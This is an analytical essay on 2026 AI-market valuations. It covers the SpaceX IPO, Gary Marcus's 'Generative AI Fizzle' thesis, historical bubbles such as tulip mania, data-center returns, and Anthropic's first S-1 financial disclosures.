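Jeremy Grantham, the 87-year-old co-founder of the investment firm GMO, went furthest, calling the sale "the craziest IPO in the history of man" (Altus, 2026, *Famed permabear warns SpaceX IPO could be laughed at in 50 years*). He expects SpaceX to fall far short of the promises in its prospectus. He doesn't expect it to go out of business, though, and he said he might invest in Starlink on its own.

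Grantham also thinks a high share price can partly justify itself. In his account, Musk talked Tesla's shares up to several times their worth, sold new ones, used the money to build factories that made the company more valuable, and then did it all again. SpaceX would have to repeat this on a much larger scale, and Grantham doubts the market will stay enthusiastic long enough. His view that SpaceX would need to keep raising money is consistent with its accounts. If its cash kept falling as fast as in the first quarter, the $75 billion would last about two years.

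Grantham, one of SpaceX's harshest critics, said he would buy at 10 or 15 cents on the dollar. Based on the June 26 price, that is $15 to $23 a share, or $200 billion to $300 billion for the company. That is still 11 to 16 times its 2025 revenue, several times the ordinary ratio of market value to revenue.

In Crooked Timber's *One big grift* (2026), the Australian economist John Quiggin thought the future of AI was unclear enough that someone could defend the large valuations of AI companies other than SpaceX, but he saw no pretence of rationality in SpaceX's valuation. He adopted the argument that Musk had achieved everything of value by 2020, when he was worth $24 billion, and that his fortune had since multiplied about fifty times. Starlink doesn't fit that argument, because its subscribers have more than quadrupled since 2023.

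One defender, Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, promised to hold his SpaceX shares "forever". He said the company had the biggest vision, markets and moat of any in history, according to Stocktwits. As a shareholder he had a financial interest in saying so, and he gave no figures. His claim about the moat is plausible for rockets and satellites, which few rivals can match. It's much less plausible for Grok, and AI makes up nearly all of the forecast market.

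The newsletter Big Technology made a more modest case. It conceded that the price was far higher than the accounts warranted, but suggested that a few of the long-term promises coming true might be enough to justify it. Someone can accept nearly everything the critics say about the most likely outcome and still think the price is fair. The table below uses invented odds to show how. Each column gives a set of chances that would justify one of the valuations.

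| Outcome | Worth today | Odds for the offer price | Odds for Damodaran's estimate | Odds for the June 16 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the AI and space plans succeed | $10 trillion | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| SpaceX becomes a large, profitable company | $2 trillion | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Little succeeds apart from Starlink | $0.3 trillion | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| Average value | | $1.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $2.9 trillion |

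A poor result is the most likely outcome in all three columns. The gap between Damodaran's $1.3 trillion estimate and the offer price depends on whether the best outcome has one chance in twenty or one in ten, which nobody can determine from 2025 accounts. University of Maryland professors David Kirsch and Brent Goldfarb similarly argued in the Smith School's *SpaceX’s Record IPO Tests the Limits of Narrative Driven Valuation* (2026) that the valuation reflected hopes for AI and computing in orbit as much as the existing business.

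The peak price is much harder to defend. To justify it, buyers would have had to more than double their estimate of the best outcome between Friday and Tuesday. A shortage of shares explains the peak better than anything they could have learned about Mars or data centers in those four days.

### New shares as a warning sign

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm* that Lamont, whose warning about profit forecasts came just before the June 5 sell-off, looks for four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, a widespread belief that prices are too high but will keep rising, a flood of new investors, and heavy issuance, meaning companies sell many new shares. In February 2026 he found every sign except issuance. Companies were buying back about $1 trillion of their own stock and IPOs were rare, so he said there was no bubble yet. In the week of the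 SpaceX sale, he said that "the season of chaos is at hand."

Issuance matters to him because companies know more about their own prospects than outsiders do. Suppose a company's managers believe a share is worth $100. If it trades at $150, they can sell new shares and make existing owners richer at the expense of the buyers. If it trades at $70, they do better by buying shares back. When many companies sell at once, their managers probably think prices are high. New shares also relieve the kind of shortage that had raised SpaceX's share price.

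Basis Point Insight's *What SpaceX's IPO Tells Us About the AI Bubble* finds the same rush to sell in six earlier bubbles, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the dotcom boom. Such a list can't show how reliable the sign is, because it leaves out the times when companies sold many shares and no crash followed.

Companies also sell shares when they have something expensive to build. Eisman mentioned that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised $85 billion in stock because its AI spending would reach $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, up from $80 billion the year before. Its managers may just have needed the money. Still, managers who thought their shares were cheap would have preferred to borrow, and Alphabet could certainly have borrowed more. The SpaceX IPO and Alphabet's sale together raised $160 billion, much less than the buybacks Lamont had seen in February. They were a large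 change from a quiet market, but two big sales don't yet show that companies in general are rushing to sell shares.

### What happened to the tulips

Before he wrote his essay on the Fizzle, Marcus had already compared SpaceX with tulip mania, the Dutch craze for flower bulbs that ended in February 1637. Most people know the story from *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds* (1841), by the Scottish journalist Charles Mackay. In Mackay's version, the whole nation took part, even maidservants and chimney sweeps. One buyer offered twelve acres of building land for a single bulb, and a sailor ate another, thinking it was an onion. When prices collapsed, Mackay wrote, merchants were reduced almost to begging and the country's trade took years to recover.

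The outline is right. Rich collectors prized tulips with streaked petals. The virus that caused the streaks also weakened the bulbs, so the finest varieties multiplied slowly and stayed rare. In 1636 many new traders joined in. Bulbs stay in the ground through the winter, so the traders met in taverns to buy and sell promises to deliver them the following summer. Most buyers put down little or no money. In the first week of February 1637 the bidding failed in Haarlem and the panic spread to other towns. Most buyers then refused to pay. In 1638 Haarlem let them cancel their contracts by paying 3.5% of the agreed price.

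Peter Garber, an economist, argued in *Tulipmania* (1989) that the prices of the rare bulbs made sense. A tulip bulb produces new bulbs that a grower can sell, so the price of the first bulb of a fashionable variety includes part of the value of all its descendants. If it becomes a thousand bulbs, each can sell for a hundredth of the original price and the stock is still worth ten times as much. Garber found that rare bulbs lost value after 1637 at about the same rate as prized bulbs in the following century, when there was no talk of a mania. He couldn't explain the prices of common bulbs this way. Some rose more than twentyfold in about a month and then lost nearly all of that gain, which he attributed to a tavern game among people who had little to lose.

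Earl Thompson, also an economist, offered a different explanation in *The tulipmania: Fact or artifact?* (2007). He thought traders had come to expect that the authorities would let buyers cancel cheaply. A buyer who promises 1,000 guilders but can cancel for 35 is in effect paying 35 guilders for an option, so he may agree to a price far above what he thinks the bulb is worth. If Thompson was right, buyers were not committed to paying the famous prices. The timing weakens his explanation, because Haarlem set the 3.5% fee more than a year after the crash, and he has to assume that traders expected something like it.

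The historian Anne Goldgar searched the Dutch archives for *Tulipmania: Money, Honor, and Knowledge in the Dutch Golden Age* (2007). She found only 37 people who had paid more than 300 guilders for a bulb, about a year's wages for a skilled craftsman. Most of the traders she found were merchants and prosperous artisans, and she saw no evidence of a wave of bankruptcies. Mackay's colorful details come largely from pamphlets that mocked the trade. Goldgar thinks the crash damaged trust more than wealth, because so many respectable people had broken their word.

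In SpaceX's first days of trading, as in the winter of 1637, the price of something scarce rose very fast, with no obvious news about its worth, and then fell. But unlike the tulip buyers, SpaceX's buyers had paid in full, and the company kept their $75 billion whatever happened to the shares afterwards. It also owned Starlink, which had ten million customers paying every month. Tulip bulbs could produce more bulbs, but they didn't provide that kind of regular income. If SpaceX's shares fell by 90%, their owners would still hold part of a profitable satellite business, which is why Grantham was willing to name a price at which he would buy.

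The comparison also understates how many people a crash could hurt. If Goldgar is right, the tulip crash hurt a few hundred people and hardly affected the Dutch economy, whereas index funds were about to put SpaceX shares into millions of retirement accounts.

Garber's rare bulbs fit a different part of Marcus's argument. They lost value because growers could grow more of them, even though the flowers were as beautiful as ever. Marcus expects LLMs to lose value in much the same way.

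*America’s 250th birthday has Elon Musk and a record IPO* (Lamont, 2026) gives another precedent for SpaceX, the "scriptomania" of 1791, when Alexander Hamilton's new Bank of the United States sold shares to the public. Buyers paid a $25 deposit and received scrip, a certificate they could trade before paying the rest. The price of scrip rose more than tenfold in about five weeks, then dropped sharply in August. The bank stayed in business for twenty years and paid regular dividends, but that did little to help anyone who had bought scrip at its peak.

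## Late June 2026: the essay, and whether AI prices would fall separately or together

Marcus published "The Generative AI Fizzle™" on Friday, June 26, 2026. He wrote that he had coined the term the day before, the same day the *Financial Times* ran his op-ed comparing AI to airlines. SpaceX's shares had reached their high of $225.64 ten days before the essay, and Marcus offered "thoughts and prayers for those that bought 10 days ago at 225." By then those buyers had lost about a third of their money.

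Marcus had "no doubt" that a lot of things in AI were overvalued, but he argued that they need not all lose value at once. He was much less confident about timing, and warned in a disclaimer that anything could happen in the market at any time. In August 2024 he had felt that the collapse would happen "very soon", but it had not happened.

One thinly traded share is weak evidence about a whole industry. The op-ed's familiar argument about price wars is better. Ma reports that Marcus described the developers' margins in the op-ed as "low or even negative".

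Prices were falling broadly in the week the essay suggested they might fall separately. On the day it appeared, the Nasdaq was heading for its worst weekly loss in more than a year, Fortune (2026) reported, and even the bonds SpaceX had sold a few days before were losing value. *SpaceX's multi-billion-dollar wipeout is a reality check for the whole AI trade* (Randall, 2026) reports the view of Christopher Della Fave, of the advisory firm Post Oak Group, that investors increasingly wanted proof of earnings as well as a good story. If investors start wanting that proof from one AI company, they will probably want it from the others too.

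### What "fizzle" adds to "bubble"

Most people who predict the end of a bubble expect it to be sudden. Marcus had predicted a sudden end himself, as in TweakTown's *Expert warns AI improvements have plateaued, financial bubble pop incoming*. The week before the essay, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI developers raised their prices. Constantin (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was then raising $1 billion for his own AI venture.

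Marcus claimed in June that AI prices might fall separately, although the word "fizzle" suggests that they will fall slowly. Prices can fall slowly and still fall together, as they do in a long bear market. If each company's shares instead crashed in a single day, with the crashes spread over two years, that would be a Fizzle in the June sense.

The term does not specify which assets will fall, how far or by when. Scott Galloway, who teaches marketing at NYU, was more specific. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported on June 5 that he expected AI valuations to fall by 50% to 70% within 24 months, so his forecast can be checked by June 2028.

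A prediction of piecemeal decline is very easy to get right if it gives no size or date. Meta and Nvidia each lost about two-thirds of their value or more between late 2021 and late 2022, and both later reached new highs. A prediction that several AI companies will at some point lose half their value is almost certainly right, but the same could have been said of most young industries.

Marcus's claim that AI was overvalued would be wrong if people who bought shares in AI companies in late June 2026 earned an ordinary return because the companies' profits grew enough. At 10% a year, a $1 trillion company would have to be worth $1.61 trillion after five years, including any dividends. If most of the large AI companies managed that by mid-2031 and had the profits to support it, Marcus would have been wrong, whatever their share prices did in between.

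The claim about separate falls is harder to refute, because Marcus said only that prices need not fall together. A simultaneous crash would be consistent with that, but it would make the new term fairly pointless. The Fizzle is more useful as a prediction that AI companies' prices will peak many months apart, and that each will fall mainly because of news about that company's business. That prediction would be wrong if most of the large declines began within the same few weeks. A fall that soon reverses, as Nvidia's did in early 2025, shouldn't count as support for Marcus.

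### Five prices that halve

Suppose five assets are each worth 100, and each eventually loses half its value. If they all halve on the same day, the total drops 50%, from 500 to 250. The table shows what happens if they halve one at a time.

| Assets that have halved | Total value | Fall since the previous row | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | | |
| One | 450 | 10% | 10% |
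| Two | 400 | 11.1% | 20% |
| Three | 350 | 12.5% | 30% |
| Four | 300 | 14.3% | 40% |
| Five | 250 | 16.7% | 50% |

The percentages in the third column grow because the same loss of 50 comes out of a smaller total each time. Someone who owned all five assets would lose 250 either way. But investors commonly call a 10% fall a correction and a 20% fall a bear market. If the assets fell one at a time, investors would see five corrections, and after each one they could reasonably think the worst was over.

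Growth makes the pattern even harder to see. Suppose a different asset halves each year while the other four rise by 10%. The total goes from 500 to 490, 473, 448, 413 and 366. Every asset has lost half its value within a single year, but the total has never fallen by more than 12% in a year and ends only 27% below where it started. An index of AI shares is therefore a poor way to detect a Fizzle, and measuring each company against its own peak is better. UnHerd (2026) described a mild case of this on July 13. Most of the "Magnificent Seven", seven very large American technology companies, had peaked around the start of June and then declined, while the Nasdaq as a whole changed little.

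The timing of the falls matters a great deal to lenders. For example, a bank might have lent 70 against each of the five assets. When an asset halves, its owner defaults, and the bank recovers 50 and loses 20. The bank has capital of 60 and earns 25 a year from its other business. If one asset halves each year, the bank can pay for each loss out of that year's earnings, and after five years its capital has grown to 85. If all five halve in the first year, the bank loses 100, which is 15 more than its capital and earnings combined, and it fails.

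Marcus also warned in the op-ed that the damage could reach pension funds, banks or the world economy, and that in the worst case governments might bail out AI giants. Ma recalls that OpenAI once floated a government backstop for data center loans but dropped the idea after an outcry. A real Fizzle would make a bailout much less likely, because lenders would have time to recover between losses.

### Why AI prices might fall separately

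The simplest reason is that private companies' valuations stay the same between deals. In a July post on DSHR's Blog (2026), the computer scientist David Rosenthal put OpenAI's last-round valuation at about $750 billion and noted that the company had postponed an IPO planned at $1 trillion or more. The more common figure for that round, $852 billion, probably includes the $122 billion of new money. Until OpenAI raises money again or goes public, funds that own part of it can keep valuing their stakes at the old price, even if similar listed companies have lost a third of their value.

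A new funding round doesn't always correct a start-up's price. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 2% of a start-up, and the contract entitles the investor to get that money back before other shareholders receive anything. The start-up can announce a valuation of $50 billion. But if it is later sold for $10 billion, the investor gets back the full $1 billion, whereas an ordinary 2% stake would bring $200 million. That protection makes the investor willing to accept a higher valuation, so a struggling company can avoid announcing a lower one.

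A private company's valuation can change all at once. Marcus has said for years that OpenAI might become the WeWork of AI. WeWork leased offices and rented them out in smaller units, and the Japanese investor SoftBank had valued it at about $47 billion. In August 2019 WeWork published a prospectus for an IPO. Investors disliked what they read, the company withdrew the offering within weeks, and by October SoftBank was rescuing it at a valuation of about $8 billion. According to Long Yue (龙玥), Marcus suspects that OpenAI has delayed its own IPO because its accounts would not hold up to public scrutiny. That is speculation, since a company might also wait for a better market. But WeWork does show that a large loss can happen at one company, at a time that depends mostly on when it publishes its own filings.

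Limits on short selling also make AI prices move separately. Pessimists can easily borrow Nvidia shares to short, but SpaceX shares were difficult to borrow in June, and nobody could short OpenAI. Bad news should therefore lower Nvidia's price first. But someone who thinks OpenAI is overvalued can short Oracle or CoreWeave, which both depend on it as a customer, so doubts about a private company can push down the price of a listed one.

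Debts also fall due at different times. Two neoclouds might each have an operating profit of $1 billion a year and a $10 billion loan at 8% interest, but one has to replace its loan in 2027 and the other in 2030. If lenders have become nervous by 2027 and want 13%, the first company's annual interest bill rises from $800 million to $1.3 billion, which is more than its operating profit. The second still has $200 million a year left after interest. Its shareholders would probably notice the first company's troubles and sell early, so its share price might fall before 2030. But the company would have three more years to find more customers or pay off some of its debt.

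The businesses themselves differ in what can hurt them. The table gives the likely first effect of four events on each kind of company.

| Event | Model developers | Chipmakers | Neoclouds | Companies that buy AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers start a price war | Lose | May gain if use rises | May gain if use rises | Gain |
| New models need far less computing | Lower costs, but more rivals | Lose unless use grows enough | Lose unless use grows enough | Gain |
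| Lenders demand higher interest | Lose if they need to borrow | Lose some sales | Lose most | Little change |
| AI proves less useful than expected | Lose | Lose | Lose | Lose what they spent on it |

Only the last event hurts everyone. A price war, which Marcus mainly expects, moves money from the developers to their customers. The effects on Microsoft could be mixed. According to Ma, it was changing its Copilot Cowork agent to usage-based pricing because heavy users cost so much to serve, and it was looking at open models as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If the cheaper models were good enough, Microsoft would save money on Copilot, but its large stake in OpenAI would be worth less.

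Krugman makes a similar distinction in *When the Chips Are Down*. He argues that AI spending can be justified only if AI brings large economic benefits and the companies that moved first keep a large share of them. He worries most about Chinese models that use much less computing and do most of what ChatGPT and Claude do for a much lower price. Competition from these models would hurt American developers, and it would also hurt chipmakers unless lower prices increased AI use so much that total demand for computing still rose. The day after the essay, Tully reported Eisman's advice to buy the suppliers and avoid the companies that sell AI services. That advice works only if demand for computing holds up.

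### Why they might fall together

All these reasons for separate falls are weaker if the companies depend on one another for money, as many AI companies do. Nvidia's supplier financing is one example. In a hypothetical year, Nvidia sells $100 billion of chips. Its own investments pay for $10 billion of them, and banks lend those customers another $20 billion to buy chips because Nvidia has backed them. If Nvidia stopped investing, the loans would disappear too, and its sales would fall by $30 billion, three times what it had invested. Nvidia would then have less to invest, and its other customers might have more trouble borrowing.

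The figures in that example are invented, but the dependence became a practical worry in November 2026, when Colette Kress became Nvidia's interim chief executive, succeeding Jensen Huang. Marcus quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article that said she was expected to "rein in deals" after a period of aggressive financing. A few days earlier, he had been warning on CNBC that many companies relied on Nvidia's money when a bulletin interrupted him with news that the neocloud Nscale was in trouble because it had overcommitted itself. Marcus thought Huang might have rescued it but Kress might not.

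A cut in Nvidia's financing would hurt neoclouds and start-ups first. The hyperscalers make large profits from their other businesses and can pay for many of their own chips, so Nvidia would lose most of its sales only if they also stopped buying.

Borrowing also links AI companies to one another. DSHR's Blog's *Portents Of Doom* (2026) cites an estimate from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that AI accounts for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. Pension funds and insurers buy many of these bonds and usually limit how much they lend to any one industry. As they approach their limits, each new AI borrower has to offer a higher rate, even if its own business is sound. A default at one company could also raise rates for all the others. In November Marcus reposted a report that banks were "dumping AI loans"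 and that buyers of technology bonds were refusing to take more.

Debt also makes some shares fall much further than others on the same news. Suppose a computing supplier has a contract with one large customer that is worth $150 billion if the customer pays in full. Investors think there is an 80% chance of that, so they value the contract at $120 billion. The rest of the business is worth $180 billion, so the whole business is worth $300 billion. Then bad news about the customer lowers the chance to 40%, and the contract is worth only $60 billion. The table shows the effect on shareholders, who own whatever is left after the debts.

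| Supplier's debt | Shares worth before | Shares worth after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 billion | $240 billion | 20% |
| $100 billion | $200 billion | $140 billion | 30% |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $40 billion | 60% |

The three suppliers' shares fall on the same day for the same reason but by very different amounts, so unequal falls alone don't show that prices are falling separately. By Marcus's count, Nvidia's shares lost 29%, Oracle's 35% and CoreWeave's 54% in the six months to mid-November, which is the order one would expect from how much each company relies on borrowed money.

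Investors' moods can connect companies that have no contracts with each other. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, Altman told reporters that smart people get "overexcited about a kernel of truth", and a survey from MIT suggested that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes how these events fed a wider backlash against AI. People took GPT-5's reception as evidence about every developer trying to improve its models by making them larger.

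### The warning about OpenAI's share sale

On June 17, nine days before the essay, Marcus had described a specific way prices might fall together. He told Business Insider that if OpenAI's planned IPO went badly, Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave would suffer, because investors valued them largely on the assumption that OpenAI would need enormous amounts of computing. He thought OpenAI would probably have problems if it couldn't raise money from the public markets.

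OpenAI's finances made this plausible. Stan (2026) reports in *Marcus warns OpenAI IPO could sink AI supply chain* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and was on course to burn about $27 billion in 2026, beyond what it took in. It was burning $3.7 billion a quarter, or about $15 billion a year, so the forecast assumed that spending would speed up. Marcus later said that OpenAI expected to burn about $300 billion over the following three or four years. At that rate, $75 billion to $100 billion a year, the $122 billion it had raised in March would last about 15 to 20 months.

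OpenAI also had to pay for its $300 billion contract with Oracle. If it spread the payments evenly over five years, it would owe Oracle $60 billion a year, more than twice what it expected to burn in cash in 2026. Oracle would have to buy chips and borrow money well before most of those payments arrived, and it would still owe its lenders if OpenAI couldn't pay.

How far the damage spread would depend on why OpenAI was in trouble. If it was losing customers to Anthropic and Google, those two companies would need more chips to serve them. Oracle could lose a very large contract and have to find new tenants, probably at lower prices, but Nvidia might lose little. If businesses in general were spending less on AI, there would be no new tenants, and Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave would all suffer. Stan reports that business spending on AI was already cooling, which would make the second case more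 likely, though slower growth is very different from a fall.

The warning and the essay are compatible, since the warning was conditional and the essay said only that prices need not fall together. But they are in tension, because the more a company's price depends on OpenAI, the less likely it is to fall on its own. Marcus could reply that dominoes fall one after another. That is plausible for unpaid bills, which might take a year to pass from OpenAI to Oracle and then to Oracle's lenders, but less so for shares, because investors who saw OpenAI's IPO fail would sell Oracle and CoreWeave that afternoon.

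The two views could each hold at a different stage. Companies with particular weaknesses could fall one by one while money remained easy to raise. Then, if a company as important as OpenAI or Nvidia got into trouble, the rest could fall together. OpenAI postponed its IPO, which left this untested. The delay avoided a bad first day of trading but left the company dependent on private investors for longer.

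### Unpaid bills and changes of mood

Marcus came close to this combination two months later in *Two ways it might all fall apart* (Marcus, 2026), published on August 24, which opens with Hemingway's character who went bankrupt gradually and then suddenly. He still expected "the whole thing to collapse, sooner or later", adding "Maybe suddenly, or maybe as a slow fizzle." In June he had used "Fizzle" to mean many things losing value without one general collapse, but by August he was using it for a slow version of the collapse itself. This broadens his forecast, because either a quick crash or a long decline would now fit it.

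The post also names two causes, psychology and "unpaid bills", and says they can overlap. Companies miss payments on different dates, so bills on their own would tend to make companies fail one at a time, whereas a change in investors' mood can affect every listed share in a day. The two causes overlap when one missed payment makes lenders look harder at other borrowers. In the two-neocloud example, the company with a loan until 2030 is safe from the bills for a while, but its shareholders may still panic in 2027.

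Marcus had mostly emphasized psychology. In November he compared investors in generative AI to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and doesn't fall until he looks down, and said he had never been able to predict when they would look. This fairly describes why his dates had been wrong, but it also conveniently means that a high price never counts as evidence against him. The theory of unpaid bills is easier to test, because companies publish their debts and when they must repay them.

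### Airlines and the return on data centers

The argument so far assumes that AI companies are overvalued. Whether this is true of the hyperscalers depends on how much their data centers will earn. They spend so much that a cut would affect nearly all their suppliers.

The headline in Ma's article applies Marcus's airline comparison to hyperscalers, but in the op-ed Marcus was writing about LLMs, which he thought unlikely to produce the near monopolies that make today's technology giants so hard to challenge. The comparison fits LLM developers better, because a hyperscaler with a weak AI business still has income from advertising, shopping or office software, and an airline usually has no comparable source of income.

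An industry with thin margins can lose its weaker companies one by one for years, and also need a rescue when something hurts all of them at once. Both have happened to U.S. airlines. Pan Am shut down in 1991, United filed for bankruptcy in 2002, Delta and Northwest filed on the same day in 2005, and American Airlines followed in 2011, even though the number of passengers grew for most of that time. The September 11 attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic hurt all the airlines at once, and the federal government helped them both times.

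A passenger jet can fly for 25 years, and its owner can sell it to another airline, but new chips can make older ones uneconomic much sooner. Optimists often compare data centers to railroads, whose tracks remained useful after many investors had lost their money. Marcus replies that most chips lose value as better ones appear, and that more efficient kinds of AI might not need so many.

How long the chips last makes a large difference to profits. If half of the hyperscalers' $700 billion of spending in 2026 went on chips that lasted five years, those chips would lose $70 billion in value a year. If they lasted only three years, they would lose about $117 billion a year. But an old chip that still has paying customers has some value even when a faster one exists, and the buildings and power connections will outlast several generations of chips.

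Jim Chanos makes his case against data centers in terms of returns, which he and Marcus discussed on the *RiskReversal* podcast in September 2026. He looks at the incremental return on invested capital, the extra profit a company earns each year on the extra money it has invested. He forecasts that this return will fall below the cost of capital by mid-2027. According to Long Yue, the forecast applies even to the best placed hyperscaler, and Chanos thinks the market is not at all prepared for it.

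A company's overall return can hide the problem. Suppose a hyperscaler has $400 billion invested in older businesses that earn $120 billion a year, a return of 30%. It then spends $200 billion on AI data centers that earn $14 billion a year, or 7%. Its overall return is still 22%, which looks excellent. But if investors could earn 10% elsewhere, $14 billion a year is worth only $140 billion, so the company has lost $60 billion of value on the data centers.

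Chanos says that even traditional cloud data centers earned low to mid single-digit returns before tax while the cloud business was growing fast. On the day of the conversation, Goldman Sachs had raised its forecast for total data center spending to between $10 trillion and $12 trillion. To earn 10% on that, the owners would need profits of $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year after paying to replace worn-out equipment.

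He thinks Microsoft and Meta earn the highest returns of the hyperscalers on their new investment, because Microsoft can sell AI to its business customers and Meta can use it on its billions of consumers. This supports the idea that AI prices would fall separately. But if the hyperscalers' returns dropped below the cost of capital at around the same time, as his forecast implies, several of them might cut spending together, and Nvidia and the companies that build data centers would lose orders from all of them.

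The hyperscalers' usual answer, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google have repeatedly given investors, is that customers want more computing than they can supply. This is good evidence that the data centers are not standing empty, and unmet demand is a sensible reason to build more. But some of those customers, including OpenAI, pay with investors' money and could stop buying if it ran out. A full data center also does not necessarily earn a good return. Airlines have filled more than four-fifths of their seats in recent years but kept only a few cents of each dollar of revenue as profit.

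The hyperscalers have a better reply, which is that Chanos counts a data center as invested capital while it is still under construction and earning nothing, so returns look worst when a company is building fastest. In the example above, suppose $80 billion of the $200 billion had gone into unfinished data centers. The $14 billion of profit would then come from the other $120 billion, a return of almost 12%, and the company would be making money on its new investment. Chanos's forecast for 2027 therefore depends heavily on what the unfinished data centers earn once they open.

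## June to November 2026: what the accounts and studies of use showed

Anthropic published its accounts for the first time on October 26, 2026, in the prospectus for its IPO, and added its third-quarter results a week later. Before the prospectus, people arguing about its finances had relied on leaks and guesses. In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, the economist Brad DeLong reproduces the opening of an August post in which Marcus disputed two of the more optimistic claims. The investor Gavin Baker had said that Anthropic made money on every token, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had projected that it would probably end the year with $100 billion to $150 billion of revenue. Patel later partly retracted his projection.

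Baker's claim can be true even if Anthropic loses money overall, because the cost of producing a token doesn't include the cost of training the model. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so its total for the year will be far below $100 billion, the bottom of Patel's range. If Patel meant the yearly rate of revenue at the end of December, another quarter of growth like the last one would bring that rate to about $100 billion.

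### From $17 billion of revenue to a $23.3 billion loss

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 30, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate Anthropic alone would take in $68 billion a year, well above the $30 or $40 billion that Marcus guessed in March 2025 for LLMs in general. Quarterly growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year, though few companies grow that fast for long.

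The adjusted profits in the table are worked out from the margins Anthropic gave.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating profit | about $2.2 billion | about $2.5 billion |

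Operating expenses are the costs of running the business, such as computing and salaries. Anthropic mainly blamed the operating loss on computing it had rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of charges for a program that matches its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have stayed profitable, with an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

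The adjusted figures leave out the donation charges and the shares Anthropic gives its staff as pay. Those shares are a real cost to the other owners, so leaving them out makes the company's finances look better than they are. The figures are still useful for comparing the two quarters, and the comparison supports Marcus. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion but adjusted profit by only about $0.3 billion, or 6 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, which is much less than it should be if the company is becoming more profitable as it grows.

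The net loss of $23.3 billion is about forty times the operating loss because it also includes losses on the company's financing. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, a lender might put in $1 billion that it can exchange for 1% of a company valued at $100 billion. If the valuation rises to $300 billion, the lender can claim shares worth $3 billion. The company records a debt of $3 billion and a loss of $2 billion, although it has paid out nothing.

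The other shareholders do bear a cost, because they have sold 1% of the company for a third of its new price. But the charge is unrelated to whether Claude makes money. The charge also depends on the valuation, so if Marcus is right that Anthropic is overvalued, the loss is exaggerated too. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the net loss for nine months at $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge of this kind.

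Anthropic's cash figures are harder to misread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1* that its revenue had also overtaken its computing costs. In 2024 Marcus had expected the developers' profits to be "elusive, or modest at best". "Modest" describes Anthropic's third quarter quite well, but the company was not close to running out of money.

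### Marcus's objection to the draft

The October 26 version of Anthropic's draft S-1 omitted third-quarter figures in places. Marcus (2026), in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1*, compared the omission to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story that did nothing in the night-time. Earlier that day, he had told readers to watch for what Anthropic disclosed about recent demand. He thought demand might have weakened because companies had stopped urging staff to use as many tokens as possible ("tokenmaxxing") and cheaper models had become more popular.

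Mowshowitz answered that the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing, too soon for Anthropic to prepare full results to the standard a prospectus requires. He expected the figures to appear in the next amendment, and they did. They were slightly better than the preliminary ones he quoted from Bloomberg, with an adjusted margin of 15% instead of 11%, so Anthropic was probably not hiding anything.

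Marcus was right to ask about the missing quarter, though, because it did turn out to be weaker. Mowshowitz agreed that growth had been poor, but he blamed a run of unpopular models, a strong rival from OpenAI and perhaps the summer, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right, the slowdown was temporary. But one quarter of data isn't enough to tell whether he is right or whether customers were finding cheaper models good enough, in which case a better Claude might not bring them back.

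### The $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments is not included in that total. These promises don't count as expenses until Anthropic receives what it has ordered, so they hardly affect the quarter's loss.

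Developers sign long contracts because renting computing for short periods is expensive. If a developer can rent a machine for $1.50 an hour by the month or $1.00 an hour for ten years, the long contract is cheaper as long as the developer uses the machine more than two-thirds of the time. If demand is lower than expected and the developer uses the machine only half the time, each hour of use costs $2.00. Long contracts therefore raise Anthropic's margin if it grows as planned and lower it if it doesn't.

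The first payments look manageable. According to the Associated Press, $70 billion falls due within 12 months. That is about equal to a year of Anthropic's operating expenses at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The remaining $825 billion, spread evenly over the following nine years, would come to about $92 billion a year, well above current annual revenue. If revenue doubled from the third-quarter rate to $136 billion a year, it would cover those payments and leave about a third for everything else.

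But justifying the price takes much more than covering costs. Damodaran calculates that a $2 trillion valuation requires annual revenue of nearly $1.2 trillion in ten years. Revenue would have to grow from $68 billion by about 33% a year for the decade, and the after-tax margin would have to reach 30%, twice the adjusted margin that Anthropic now earns before tax.

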